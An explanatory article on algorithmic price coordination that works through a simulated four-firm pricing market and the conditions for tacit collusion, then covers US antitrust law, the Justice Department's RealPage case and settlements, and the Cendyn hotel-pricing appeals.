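# Algorithmic price coordination: a shared software vendor versus separately built learning algorithms

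## What separates a competitive price, tacit collusion and price fixing?

Algorithmic price coordination is a joint rise in competing sellers' prices through their pricing software. In one form, competitors buy software from one company that also receives their private business data, as the US Department of Justice alleged of RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software to landlords. In the other, each competitor runs its own learning program, and the programs can arrive at high prices with no contact beyond the prices they post. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues found this in simulations in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), and later experimenters have often reused their simulated market.

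US law distinguishes competitors who agree on a price from competitors who reach the same price independently, even though high prices hurt customers in both cases. Economists ask how far a price is above the competitive level and whether it can last, while courts ask how the firms arrived at it. Much confusion about pricing algorithms comes from using the terms of one question to answer the other.

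### A market small enough to calculate

In the standard simulated market a few firms sell one product each. They all set their prices at the same moment, see what they have sold, and then do it again, round after round. Buyers respond according to a formula known as logit demand. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses a version with four firms, in which firm i sells to this share of the buyers:

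qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) ÷ [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + … + exp((a − p₄)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

Here p is price and a is product quality, set at 2 for every firm. The parameter μ, set at 0.25, measures how different buyers consider the products; *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) notes that products become perfect substitutes as μ approaches zero. The term with a₀, set at 0, represents the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make.

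Every product has a weight that grows as its price falls, and buying nothing has a fixed weight of 1. A firm's share of the buyers is its own weight divided by the sum of all the weights. With these settings, a price cut of 0.25 multiplies a product's weight by about 2.7, so buyers respond strongly to price but do not all buy from the cheapest seller. A firm's profit in a round is its price minus 1, times its share.

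The competitive price, which economists call the Nash price, is the price at which no firm can gain in a single round of competition by changing its own price while its rivals hold theirs. In the simplest textbook model, where products are identical, this price equals cost, because a seller charging more loses all its customers to a slightly cheaper rival. Under logit demand, the competitive price is above cost because some buyers stay with a more expensive product, as *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33. Each firm sells to 24.6% of buyers and earns 0.0815, and fewer than 2% of buyers buy nothing.

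The monopoly price is the price that would maximise the firms' combined profit, which here is 2.05. At that price, each firm sells to 19.1% of buyers and earns 0.201, about two and a half times the competitive profit, and almost 24% of buyers purchase nothing.

A firm that considers only its own profit does best at a price of 1 + μ/(1 − q) = 1 + 0.25/0.754 = 1.33, where q is its own share. A single owner of all four products does best at 1 + μ/q₀ = 1 + 0.25/0.237 = 2.05, where q₀ is the share of buyers who purchase nothing. The single owner can charge more because it keeps customers who switch among its products and loses only those who leave the market, whereas an independent firm also loses customers who switch to a rival.

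Any price above 1.33 is supracompetitive in this market, which covers a wide range of outcomes. To place an outcome within that range, researchers use the collusion index, written Δ:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 under competition and 1 at full monopoly profit. If all four firms charge 1.60, each earns 0.143 and Δ is about 0.51. If all four charge 3.00, so many buyers choose not to buy that each firm earns only 0.034 and Δ falls to about −0.40, even though the remaining buyers pay far more than a monopolist would charge. A low Δ is therefore a sign of competition only if prices are low too, so Lee reports an index of prices beside Δ.

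### Why a firm might not undercut

Suppose all four firms charge 2.05. That price is good for the group, but each firm is tempted to undercut it. If the other three stay at 2.05, a firm does best that round by dropping its price to about 1.61, which roughly triples its share of the buyers.

| | Price | Share of buyers | Profit in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm, all at the competitive price | 1.33 | 24.6% | 0.0815 |
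| Each firm, all at the monopoly price | 2.05 | 19.1% | 0.201 |
| One firm that undercuts the monopoly price | 1.61 | 58.7% | 0.355 |
| Each of its three rivals in that round | 2.05 | 9.7% | 0.103 |

Lee gives a similar example in which the firm cuts to 1.50 and earns 0.34, slightly less than 0.355 because it cuts further than it needs to. In a market with only one round, every firm would see that it could gain by cutting its price, and the high price would not last.

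When firms compete repeatedly, undercutting can become unprofitable. Suppose each firm charges the monopoly price until one undercuts it, after which they all charge the competitive price forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy. How well the threat works depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. If δ is 0.95, a firm values next round's profit at 95% of this round's.

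Write M for the monopoly profit, N for the competitive profit and D for the profit from undercutting. A firm that keeps the price up earns M in every round, worth M/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that undercuts earns D once and N ever after, worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping the price up is at least as good when

M/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

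δ ≥ (D − M)/(D − N).

With the figures in the table, this is (0.355 − 0.201)/(0.355 − 0.0815), or about 0.56. A firm that undercuts gains an extra 0.154 once but loses 0.120 in every later round, so it refrains if it gives the later rounds enough weight. With two firms, the result is about 0.39. The high price is easier to hold with fewer rivals, as is ordinarily expected in concentrated markets.

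In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) derive a condition of the same form for two sellers, but they assume that a cheating seller can only drop all the way to the competitive price. In the four-firm market, that assumption would give a threshold of about 0.36, which is too low because a cheating firm would choose the more profitable cut to 1.61. Keppo and colleagues also prove that the threshold rises with the price the sellers are trying to hold. The same is true in the four-firm market, where holding 1.60 instead of 2.05 takes a δ of only about 0.26, so firms that would fail to sustain the monopoly price can still sustain a price well above the competitive one.

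Experiments in this market commonly set δ at 0.95, far above any of these thresholds. That value is plausible because δ applies to one round, and software can make rounds very short. A firm that reprices daily and discounts the future at 10% a year has a daily δ above 0.999. Such a firm is patient enough to sustain collusion, but detection may well be an obstacle.

The calculation so far assumes that rivals always notice a price cut. Keppo and colleagues extend it to sellers who notice only with some probability ρ, and the condition becomes

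δ ≥ (D − M)/[(D − M) + ρ(M − N)].

The threshold in the four-firm market rises from 0.56 to 0.72 if rivals catch a price cut half the time, and to 0.93 if they catch one cut in ten. Anything that makes secret discounts easier to see, including software that reports rivals' actual transactions, therefore makes a high price easier to maintain.

In tacit collusion, firms keep prices high without any agreement or communication, because each expects rivals to punish a price cut. The inequality gives the conditions under which this can last, but not how firms get there. At a δ of 0.95, the four firms could hold a price of 2.05, 1.60 or many values in between, and they could also stay at 1.33 forever. The obvious way for human competitors to settle on one of these prices is to talk to each other, and the law targets that conduct.

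### What the Sherman Act punishes

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute of 1890, forbids every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. *Antitrust Law* (Cross, 2021), a Federal Judicial Center guide for federal judges, explains that courts read all three nouns as meaning an agreement. A judge must decide whether independent firms agreed to restrain trade and whether the restraint was unreasonable. If there was no agreement, the section 1 claim fails, however high the price.

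An agreement in this sense is a meeting of minds, and it needs no written record or witness. Cross cites a case against makers of flat glass. An internal document at one maker's British parent company included the opinion that an 8% price rise would "hold". Less than a week later, two directors of its US subsidiary were due to play golf with an executive of a competitor. Two weeks after the game, the competitor raised its prices by essentially that amount. The appeals court held that a jury could infer an agreement from this and similar evidence.

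Another of Cross's examples is four petrol stations at a remote crossroads. One owner raises the price on the sign. The other three see it, and each decides separately to follow, knowing that the first will quickly lower the price again if they do not. Drivers pay more, just as they would if the owners had met and agreed on a price, but the owners have exchanged no assurances and broken no law.

The federal appeals court in Boston defended this result in *Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988), even though it called such prices undesirable. It explained that the problem is the remedy, because a court cannot sensibly order a firm to set its prices while ignoring how its competitors will respond. To enforce such an order in the four-firm market of the worked example, a judge would have to know that the right price is 1.33. Calculating that price requires the full demand formula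 and every firm's costs. In a real market nobody knows these precisely, and the judge would in effect become a price regulator.

Richard Posner, as a scholar, did not accept that reasoning. He argued that a firm that follows a rival's price rise has accepted an offer, and that the law could treat this as an agreement. But in 2015, as a judge in a case on text-messaging prices, he ruled that the Sherman Act does not forbid tacit collusion and doubted that it should, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust 101 Tacit Collusion*. The argument from remedy is weakest where the firms have done something specific that a court can forbid. For example, a court can order firms to stop sending confidential data to a common supplier without deciding what the right price would be.

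High parallel prices can result from lawful or unlawful conduct, so a plaintiff who points only to them will lose, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). The plaintiff must also point to "plus factors", circumstances that make an agreement the more likely explanation. The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), an appeals ruling about hotel-pricing software, gives a non-exhaustive list of three kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy.

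Cross uses "tacit agreement" for lawful parallel conduct like that of the petrol stations, while some courts use it for an unspoken agreement that breaks the law. Calling the lawful conduct "tacit collusion" and the unlawful kind "agreement" avoids this confusion.

Once a court finds an agreement, it decides whether the agreement was unreasonable, usually under the rule of reason. It studies the market and weighs the harm to competition against the benefits the defendants can show. This analysis is long and expensive, and defendants can win. For a few kinds of agreement, courts instead apply the per se rule, which presumes the harm. Price fixing among competitors is the standard example, so competitors who have agreed on a price cannot escape liability by arguing that the price was moderate or the market healthy.

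Lawyers use the image of a wheel to describe competitors who deal with a common third party instead of with each other. The hub is the third party, such as a supplier, a large customer or an agent. The spokes are the competitors, each of which deals separately with the hub. The rim is the agreement among the competitors themselves, which turns the separate dealings into one hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

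The toy retailer Toys "R" Us is a clear example. It wanted manufacturers to hold back products from discount warehouse clubs. They were unwilling to limit those sales unless their competitors did the same, so the retailer went from one to the next and passed on assurances. The appeals court found a rim, meaning an agreement among the manufacturers, even though all the messages had gone through the retailer as the hub. Cross explains that if each manufacturer had made its own deal with the retailer, a court would have judged each deal separately under the rule of reason. Plaintiffs therefore need to show a rim to use the per se rule.

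### Three meanings of "the same software"

Saying that competitors use the same pricing software can mean that they share a vendor, pool private data, or set prices by the same rule. These often occur together, but any of them can occur without the others, and each matters to a different part of the economic and legal analysis.

Competitors that buy from the same vendor may have nothing else in common. The vendor can keep each client's records separate and let each client set its own targets, much as rival firms can use the same accounting program. A shared vendor is a possible hub, but sharing it does not by itself create a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors, or change the patience condition for sustaining collusion.

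Pooling means that one competitor's nonpublic information, such as signed rents or current occupancy, feeds into another's prices. A vendor can arrange this, but so can a trade association that circulates its members' confidential figures while each member prices with its own tools. Pooling can change the economics by making rivals more likely to detect a discount. It also matters in court. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels* describes two federal appeals courts that diverged over hotel software, and identifies the alleged pooling of confidential data as an important factor in such cases.

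Competitors share a pricing rule when their programs would respond the same way to the same situation. They can do this without a common supplier or any exchange of private data, since two firms can independently copy a published method. In some of Lee's experimental markets, four copies of one language model set the prices. Each copy saw the posted prices of all four firms but only its own sales and profit, and the copies could not communicate. A common rule may make it easier for a firm to predict how rivals will react, because they reason as it does. Whether that raises prices is an empirical question and can't be inferred from the patience condition.

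In simulations, the algorithms that researchers call independent share no data and send no messages. But Lee points out that almost all the evidence comes from markets in which every seller runs the same algorithm. Most of those experiments therefore remove the common data pool but keep the common pricing rule, whereas real competitors who build their own software may share neither.

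## What did RealPage's software do, and how did the cases against it end?

RealPage, a company in Richardson, Texas, is the largest US supplier of software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. It licenses three such products: YieldStar, AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and Lease Rent Options (LRO). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the federal settlement to the court and the public, describes how they work. RealPage settled without admitting anything, so this is the government's account and has not been tested at trial.

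### One apartment's rent

Landlords use RealPage's AIRM and YieldStar software to decide what rent to charge. They keep their leases in separate property management software, such as RealPage's OneSite or Yardi's Voyager, which also handles rent payments, maintenance requests and accounts. AIRM and YieldStar collect rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy estimates from these programs. Competing landlords who use AIRM or YieldStar supply the same kinds of data. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on one of these landlords, Willow Bridge, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that landlords supplied data daily, including how many tenants had renewed, on what terms and at what price.

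LRO instead relies on data that the landlord enters by hand. The Department says these data, too, have sometimes been nonpublic and sensitive.

Asking rents are public, but the terms of signed leases are not. Suppose a landlord advertises an apartment at $2,000 a month but quietly gives the new tenant one month free. Over a 12-month lease, the tenant pays $22,000, or about $1,833 a month. A competitor reading the listings sees only the $2,000, but the data the Department describes would include the actual terms. Software that uses those terms can make a discount harder to hide, even if no landlord sees a rival's lease.

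AIRM uses three models to forecast supply and demand at a property. AI Demand predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment. Before the landlord approves a renewal rent, AI Supply I predicts how likely a current tenant is to renew. After the landlord approves an offer, AI Supply II predicts this again, since a tenant who can stay for $2,050 is more likely to renew than one who must pay $2,300. AIRM combines these forecasts with other inputs to recommend a rent for each floor plan and a price for each apartment.

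A rival's lease could affect the Dallas apartment's rent in two ways. RealPage trained its models on nonpublic data from many landlords to find general patterns in how renters behave. It also used competitors' data at runtime, when the software calculated rents for a particular property. If a property had less than two years of records, as a new building would, or too few apartments with the same layout, RealPage could fill the gap with "surrogate data" from other properties. It could also use synthetic curves, which are estimates of supply or demand made without any transaction data.

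The recommended rent also depends on how many apartments the landlord wants to fill. Suppose ten two-bedroom apartments are about to become vacant, and the software expects ten tenants to take them at $2,000. If the landlord wants to fill all ten, the software recommends about $2,000. Lowering the target to nine raises the recommended rent even though demand has not changed, because the landlord can charge more and still fill nine apartments.

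Rules called guardrails could then override the result. The Department alleged that they tended to push rents above the competitive level. One rule used competitors' data to set a price floor and a price ceiling. The software would not recommend a rent below the floor but could recommend one above the ceiling. The complaint called these a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling".

Suppose the floor is $1,800, the ceiling is $2,200, and the models are equally likely to suggest $1,700 or $2,300, for an average of $2,000. The floor raises $1,700 to $1,800, but $2,300 can pass through the ceiling unchanged, so the average recommendation becomes $2,050. The forecasts in this example have no upward bias, so the whole increase comes from the guardrail. Another guardrail raised the recommended rent once a floor plan had reached its target occupancy.

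Landlords could override a recommendation or turn on auto-accept, which put recommended rents into effect automatically. According to the Department, Willow Bridge reviewed recommendations daily and used them to set rents for floor plans and individual apartments.

Some of the alleged coordination involved people talking to each other. RealPage employed pricing advisers who helped landlords configure the software and manage revenue. RealPage and landlords also collected data from competitors through phone and email "market surveys." The Department alleged that at meetings for AIRM and YieldStar users, competing landlords discussed pricing strategies and market trends based on nonpublic data. This part of the case is closest to traditional price fixing because it concerns direct contact between competitors and does not depend on how the algorithm works.

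### RealPage's reply

RealPage denies wrongdoing and argues that its accusers misunderstand the product. It told Fortune that its software is used on fewer than 10% of US rental units and that landlords use its recommendations less than half the time (*America's landlords settle claim they used rent-setting algorithms to gouge consumers nationwide*, 2025). RealPage also said that its use of data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

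The 10% figure is compatible with the government's claim about local markets. The complaint concerns ordinary apartments in properties with at least five units and defines some markets as metropolitan areas. A company could have a small share of all US rental housing but a much larger share of the apartment buildings in one city.

The figure on how often landlords use recommendations is more relevant. If landlords reject more than half of them, the software does not control every rent, but a rejected recommendation can still affect what a landlord charges. For example, a landlord who planned to ask $1,900 might see a recommendation of $2,000 and settle on $1,950, which rejects the recommendation but still raises the rent. Only evidence from actual rents can show how large such effects were.

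### The federal claims

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage on 23 August 2024. On 7 January 2025 they amended the complaint to add six landlords: Camden, Cortland, Greystar, LivCor, Willow Bridge, and Cushman & Wakefield (with its affiliate Pinnacle). These companies manage apartments and in some cases own them.

Two of the claims rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which requires an agreement. The plaintiffs alleged that RealPage and the landlords had agreed to share sensitive information and use it in pricing. They also alleged that landlords who licensed AIRM or YieldStar had agreed with RealPage to align their pricing, because both sides knew the software would do this. As evidence, the Department cites the phrase "a rising tide rises all ships", which it says RealPage and landlords used to explain how the products would move prices. As the Department describes them,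 neither claim requires landlords to have agreed on a particular rent.

The alignment claim relies on RealPage's agreements with individual landlords and the combined effect of those agreements on competition. The agreements are easy to prove because they are software licences. It is harder to tell whether they also show an agreement among the landlords.

The third claim was against RealPage alone, under section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolisation. The Department alleged that RealPage's store of landlords' data gave it an unlawful advantage over other software companies, which could not compete unless they collected similar data. Bank, Smith and colleagues note in *DOJ Settles Its Algorithmic Price Fixing Case Against RealPage* that renters did not make this claim in their own class action.

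### What the settlement changed in the software

The Department and RealPage filed their proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. It restricts the data and features that RealPage can use, but does not set rents.

RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' nonpublic data when it calculates rents for a property. It must rely on the owner's data and on public information, such as advertised rents. A rival's unadvertised free month should therefore no longer affect the recommended rent for the Dallas apartment.

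There are two exceptions. First, if a property has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable property with a long enough history, RealPage may use surrogate data from another owner's property in a different metropolitan area. It may not use the same surrogate data for two owners in one area, since this could align their rents. Second, RealPage may make limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024, but it may not conduct new ones. The Department accepted this second exception to avoid disrupting parts of the software that it did not consider a threat to competition.

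RealPage may still train models on nonpublic data from many landlords, but the data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from an active lease. Data from a 12-month lease that began on 1 January 2026 could be used in January 2027, while data from a 15-month lease that began the same day could not be used until April 2027. After 16 months, any lease counts as inactive under the settlement, even if the tenant still lives there under a two-year contract. The Department considers this acceptable because only about 7% of US leases run for more than 12 months.

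These limits make the software less useful for monitoring rivals, because landlords can't learn much from old leases about who is offering a discount now. The limits still allow competing landlords to use the same model, which RealPage may build from their combined past data.

The settlement also restricts the use of rents in training, but RealPage may use past renewal offers to train AI Supply II because that model has to predict how tenants respond to an offered rent. RealPage cannot use nonpublic data to calculate a market rent or to rank a property against its competitors.

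The three existing models may use a property's state or region, but no more local information about its location. Future models cannot use geographic differences within the country. The Department reasons that states are usually larger than the metropolitan areas in which landlords compete, so state-level patterns should not help landlords coordinate locally. This argument is weaker for a state where most apartments are in one metropolitan area, because the state pattern will closely resemble the local one.

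**Features.** The limits on price increases and decreases must now be symmetrical, and each landlord must set them individually. If the landlord in the earlier example allows recommendations up to 10% above the $2,200 ceiling, the software must also allow them up to 10% below the $1,800 floor. Recommendations of $1,700 and $2,300 would then both pass through unchanged, and the average would return to $2,000. RealPage also cannot use competitors' nonpublic data to set the floor and ceiling.

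When a floor plan reaches its target occupancy, the software may still recommend a higher rent, but it may not use competitors' data to do so. RealPage may not artificially reduce the target number of leases. Landlords must be able to choose their own auto-accept settings, and RealPage may not require them to accept recommendations, reward them for accepting or make refusing difficult.

Pricing advisers may not reveal one owner's nonpublic data while helping another, and they must confirm under penalty of perjury that they have not done so. RealPage may not discuss pricing strategies, or market trends based on nonpublic data, at its user meetings. Its antitrust compliance officer must attend the meetings, and the company must report any such discussion to the government. Without these terms, landlords could still share in conversation the nonpublic data that the software can no longer use.

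The terms remove most current nonpublic data from the calculation but leave the shared vendor and much of the shared pricing rule in place, since competing landlords can still apply the same models to public rents and their own records. The settlement therefore responds strongly to the information-sharing claim but less strongly to the concern that common software makes competitors behave alike. According to *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026), a group that favours stronger antitrust enforcement criticised the settlement, while the government told the court that the settlement fully resolved the problem.

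### Enforcement and entry of the judgment

A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, and the government can add up to 18 months. The government chooses the monitor and RealPage pays. The government may also inspect the software's code, interview employees and review documents about how the models work. These powers matter because an outsider cannot tell from a recommended rent alone which data went into it.

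The judgment lasts seven years from the date the court enters it, although the government can end it after four. RealPage pays no damages under the settlement, but it must help the government pursue the remaining landlords, including by making at least 25 employees available for interviews. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that the judgment is neither an admission nor evidence against any party. The Department says it settled to avoid the time, expense and uncertainty of a trial.

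Before a court can enter a federal antitrust settlement as a judgment, the Tunney Act requires at least 60 days for public comments and a finding that the settlement is in the public interest. An entry dated 19 May 2026 in Law360's *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc* records that the judge had approved the RealPage settlement. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), dated the day before, is less clear because its summary refers to "preliminary approval".

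"Preliminary" is probably a mistake. Class settlements have preliminary and final approval stages, but the Tunney Act requires only one finding by the court, and by 1 May the government had already defended the settlement against criticism. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, from July, leaves some doubt because it defines the RealPage judgment as one "entered" in the case but elsewhere specifies what Willow Bridge may do after the court enters that judgment. The court most likely entered the judgment in mid-May 2026, in which case it expires in May 2033. RealPage had agreed in November 2025 to follow the terms until the court acted.

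### The landlords' federal settlements

The U.S. Department of Justice has also settled with at least five landlords. Its *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc* lists the filings for Cortland, Greystar and LivCor. The agreements with Willow Bridge and Pinnacle followed later in 2026.

| Landlord | Proposed judgment filed | Later step |
|---|---|---|
| Cortland | 7 January 2025 | Government responded to public comments on 1 May 2025 |
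| Greystar | 8 August 2025 | Court issued its final judgment on 2 March 2026 |
| LivCor | 23 December 2025 | Government requested final approval in April 2026 |
| Willow Bridge | 6 July 2026 | Public comment period began after filing |
| Pinnacle | 4 September 2026 | Court approval still pending in September 2026 |

Greystar is the largest landlord in the group and manages more than 820,000 rental units, according to Courthouse News. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026) ended the federal claims against it. From 1 April 2026, Greystar had to stop using software that recommends rents based on nonpublic data. *DOJ Seeks OK On Blackstone's LivCor Rent Price-Fixing Deal* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the Justice Department sought approval of a settlement with LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone.

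Even if RealPage were restricted, a property manager could still pool data from competing owners itself. Willow Bridge manages over 240,000 units, many of them for different owners who may compete with each other, and has its own pricing software, RaMI. Its settlement prohibits such pooling, even among Willow Bridge's own clients. The settlement also bars Willow Bridge from agreeing with a competing landlord to use a particular pricing product and from attending RealPage's user meetings.

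The rules for RaMI, Willow Bridge's own software, are stricter than those for RealPage in one respect. Willow Bridge may not train RaMI on other companies' nonpublic data, however old the data are. But the U.S. Department of Justice allows Willow Bridge to use any product that meets the terms of the RealPage judgment, including a RealPage product trained on other landlords' old leases. Willow Bridge can therefore avoid the stricter rule by buying software instead of using its own.

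If Willow Bridge chooses another vendor's product, it must obtain a certificate that the product complies or accept a monitor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Pinnacle describes similar terms for outside software. Pinnacle also promised to help with claims against the remaining defendants in the federal case, which was still open in September 2026. Multifamily Dive reported that Pinnacle did not admit fault.

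### The state cases

Nine states that had joined the federal lawsuit reached their own $7 million settlement with Greystar, according to *State AGs Continue Actions Against RealPage Landlords* (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2025). The states are California, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota, North Carolina, Oregon and Tennessee. They also settled with LivCor for $7 million. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that the judge entered the judgment in June 2026.

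RealPage has argued that its federal settlement leaves nothing for the states to pursue. In September 2026, a group of states asked the North Carolina court to reject that argument, according to Monterose (2026), in *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The states' claims therefore survived the settlement's approval in May, at least until the court rules on the argument.

Other attorneys general have claims before the federal court in Nashville, Tennessee, which also handles the renters' lawsuits. In July 2026 the judge ruled that the District of Columbia, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington could seek civil fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords. They could not seek compensation for residents, because the renters' settlements with landlords blocked those claims, according to Law360's *IN RE: Realpage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation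 (No. II)*.

The District of Columbia has settled with several landlords. Two agreed to pay $1.4 million and change their pricing practices (Brown, *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*, 2026). Three months later, two more agreed to pay $9.3 million (Monterose, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*, 2026).

### The renters' class action

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment companies in late 2022. In their combined case in Nashville, they allege a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with RealPage as the hub and the landlords as the spokes. In December 2023, the court refused a request from RealPage and several landlords to dismiss the case. According to Taft's *RealPage Saga Continues*, the judge gave most weight to the allegation that landlords handed over confidential data knowing that RealPage required the same from their competitors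 and would use all of it to recommend rents. The court decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim, not that the landlords had conspired.

The landlords then settled in two rounds. In October 2025, 26 defendants agreed to pay a total of $141.8 million, in amounts from $550,000 to $50 million, according to Freshfields' *Key development in the algorithmic collusion saga*. The second round became public in May 2026 and added 11 settlements worth just over $218 million. Equity Residential agreed to pay $56 million, and Camden and Mid-America agreed to pay $53 million each, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage rent-fixing settlements pass $200M (and counting)* (2026).

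The two rounds of settlements total $359,925,000. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, defines the class as people and entities who rented at properties licensed to use YieldStar, AIRM or LRO between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025. Class members have until 29 January 2027 to submit a claim. The class includes millions of renters, and even if it had only two million, the average payment would be about $180 before legal fees.

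The settling landlords deny wrongdoing but agreed to change their conduct. Those in the second round promised to stop supplying nonpublic data for RealPage's recommendations and to stop using versions of the software that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, according to Multifamily Dive. These promises reinforce the federal settlement by restricting the landlords who supply the data as well as RealPage, which processes it.

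On 15 October 2026, the court approved all 37 settlements, which cover 41 defendants. Press reports disagree about whether this ended the case. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) describes the lawsuit as settled. But Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, a Swedish report citing Bloomberg, says it continues against RealPage and other defendants.

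The court documents support Realtid. The filing that Strupp quotes dismisses the action only "as to the Settling Defendants", and the official settlement website does not list RealPage among them. *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, by Robins Kaplan, a law firm that represents the renters, also says the litigation continues against additional defendants. RealPage therefore still faces the renters' claim for damages, which federal antitrust law triples if they win. The renters will have to prove that claim themselves, because RealPage's settlement with the government does not count as evidence against it.

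## When do courts treat shared pricing software as an agreement?

Every landlord or hotel that licenses pricing software has an agreement with the vendor. To win a price-fixing case, customers must show that the competitors also agreed with each other, and direct evidence of that is rare. Two federal appeals courts have considered when a judge may infer such an agreement from the use of shared software. Both cases involve casino hotels and the same vendor, Cendyn. In August 2025, in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, the Ninth Circuit ruled against guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. On 29 July 2026, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, the Third Circuit revived a claim by guests of Atlantic City hotels. According to Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026), several trial courts had already thrown out similar claims.

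Both appeals concerned a motion to dismiss, a defendant's request to end a case before the two sides exchange evidence. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they make a violation plausible. The Third Circuit therefore decided only that the guests' complaint was sufficient. It made no findings about whether the hotels had conspired or how the software works.

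### Why the Las Vegas guests lost

Cendyn's main product, GuestRev, recommends room prices at least once a day. Each hotel continuously supplies its own prices and occupancy. It can also put GuestRev on "autopilot" so that recommended prices go straight into the hotel's management system. Another tool, RevCaster, collects competitors' public prices for GuestRev to use.

The guests claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use Cendyn's software and follow its recommendations, which would be a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, and argued that this was illegal per se. They also claimed that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together raised prices, even if the hotels had no agreement with each other, and argued that this failed the rule of reason (Inside Class Actions, *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims*, 2025).

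In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit considered whether hotels' licences for pricing software themselves restrained competition for rooms on the Las Vegas Strip. A Nevada trial judge had dismissed this claim and the guests' other claim, that the hotels had conspired with one another. The guests dropped the conspiracy claim on appeal, so the court assumed that each hotel had chosen the software independently.

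Bea concluded that the licences did not limit how the hotels could compete. Each licence required the hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply software, but the hotel could still reject the recommendations or buy other products. Bea contrasted this with a contract that sets the lowest price at which a shop may resell a manufacturer's goods. Such a contract limits how the shop can compete, so courts examine it under the rule of reason.

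The guests pointed to a 1960 case in which the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association that had circulated a price list. The list did not bind the dealers, just as Cendyn's recommendations did not bind the hotels. But the dealers had agreed with each other to use the list as a starting point, and Judge Bea held that this agreement, rather than the list itself, restrained competition.

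Bea also considered whether the licences weakened the hotels' incentive to compete. If a research firm told several hotels that guests like to sleep late after a night at the casino, each hotel might start charging for a late checkout, but each would still want to win customers from the others. This comparison works well for software that studies customers, but less well for software that also uses rivals' private prices, because those prices could help a hotel predict whether a price cut would win customers or start a price war. Bea acknowledged that his analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information, which the guests had not alleged.

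Finally, the guests asked the court to consider the combined effect of all the licences. Bea refused because no licence restrained competition on its own, and treating them as one scheme would have revived the claim the guests had abandoned. The higher prices did not change this, since a firm may lawfully raise its own prices. He wrote that if any contract followed by higher prices were enough, a hotel might have to defend its business under the rule of reason because it had hired someone to paint the dining room.

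The Ninth Circuit therefore applied neither the per se rule nor the rule of reason. Bea said that hotels can be liable for price fixing if they agree among themselves to follow a vendor's recommendations, even nonbinding ones. He did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by independently giving a vendor binding control over its prices.

### What the Atlantic City guests alleged

The trial judge dismissed the Atlantic City guests' hub-and-spoke claim for lack of a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels. After *Gibson*, the hotels told the Third Circuit that the Las Vegas claims were "nearly identical" to the guests', according to Law360's *CORNISH-ADEBIYI et al v. CAESARS ENTERTAINMENT, INC. et al* (2023). The Third Circuit nevertheless revived the guests' claim, in an opinion by Judge McKee.

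The most important difference was in what the guests alleged about private data. Cendyn is giving ordinary advice if it uses a hotel's occupancy only to recommend that hotel's own rates, but it is pooling data if it also uses the figure to recommend a rival's rates.

The trial judge thought the Atlantic City guests had not alleged this kind of pooling. The Third Circuit read the same complaint as alleging that the software processed each hotel's nonpublic data "along with" data from competitors (Holland & Knight, 2026).

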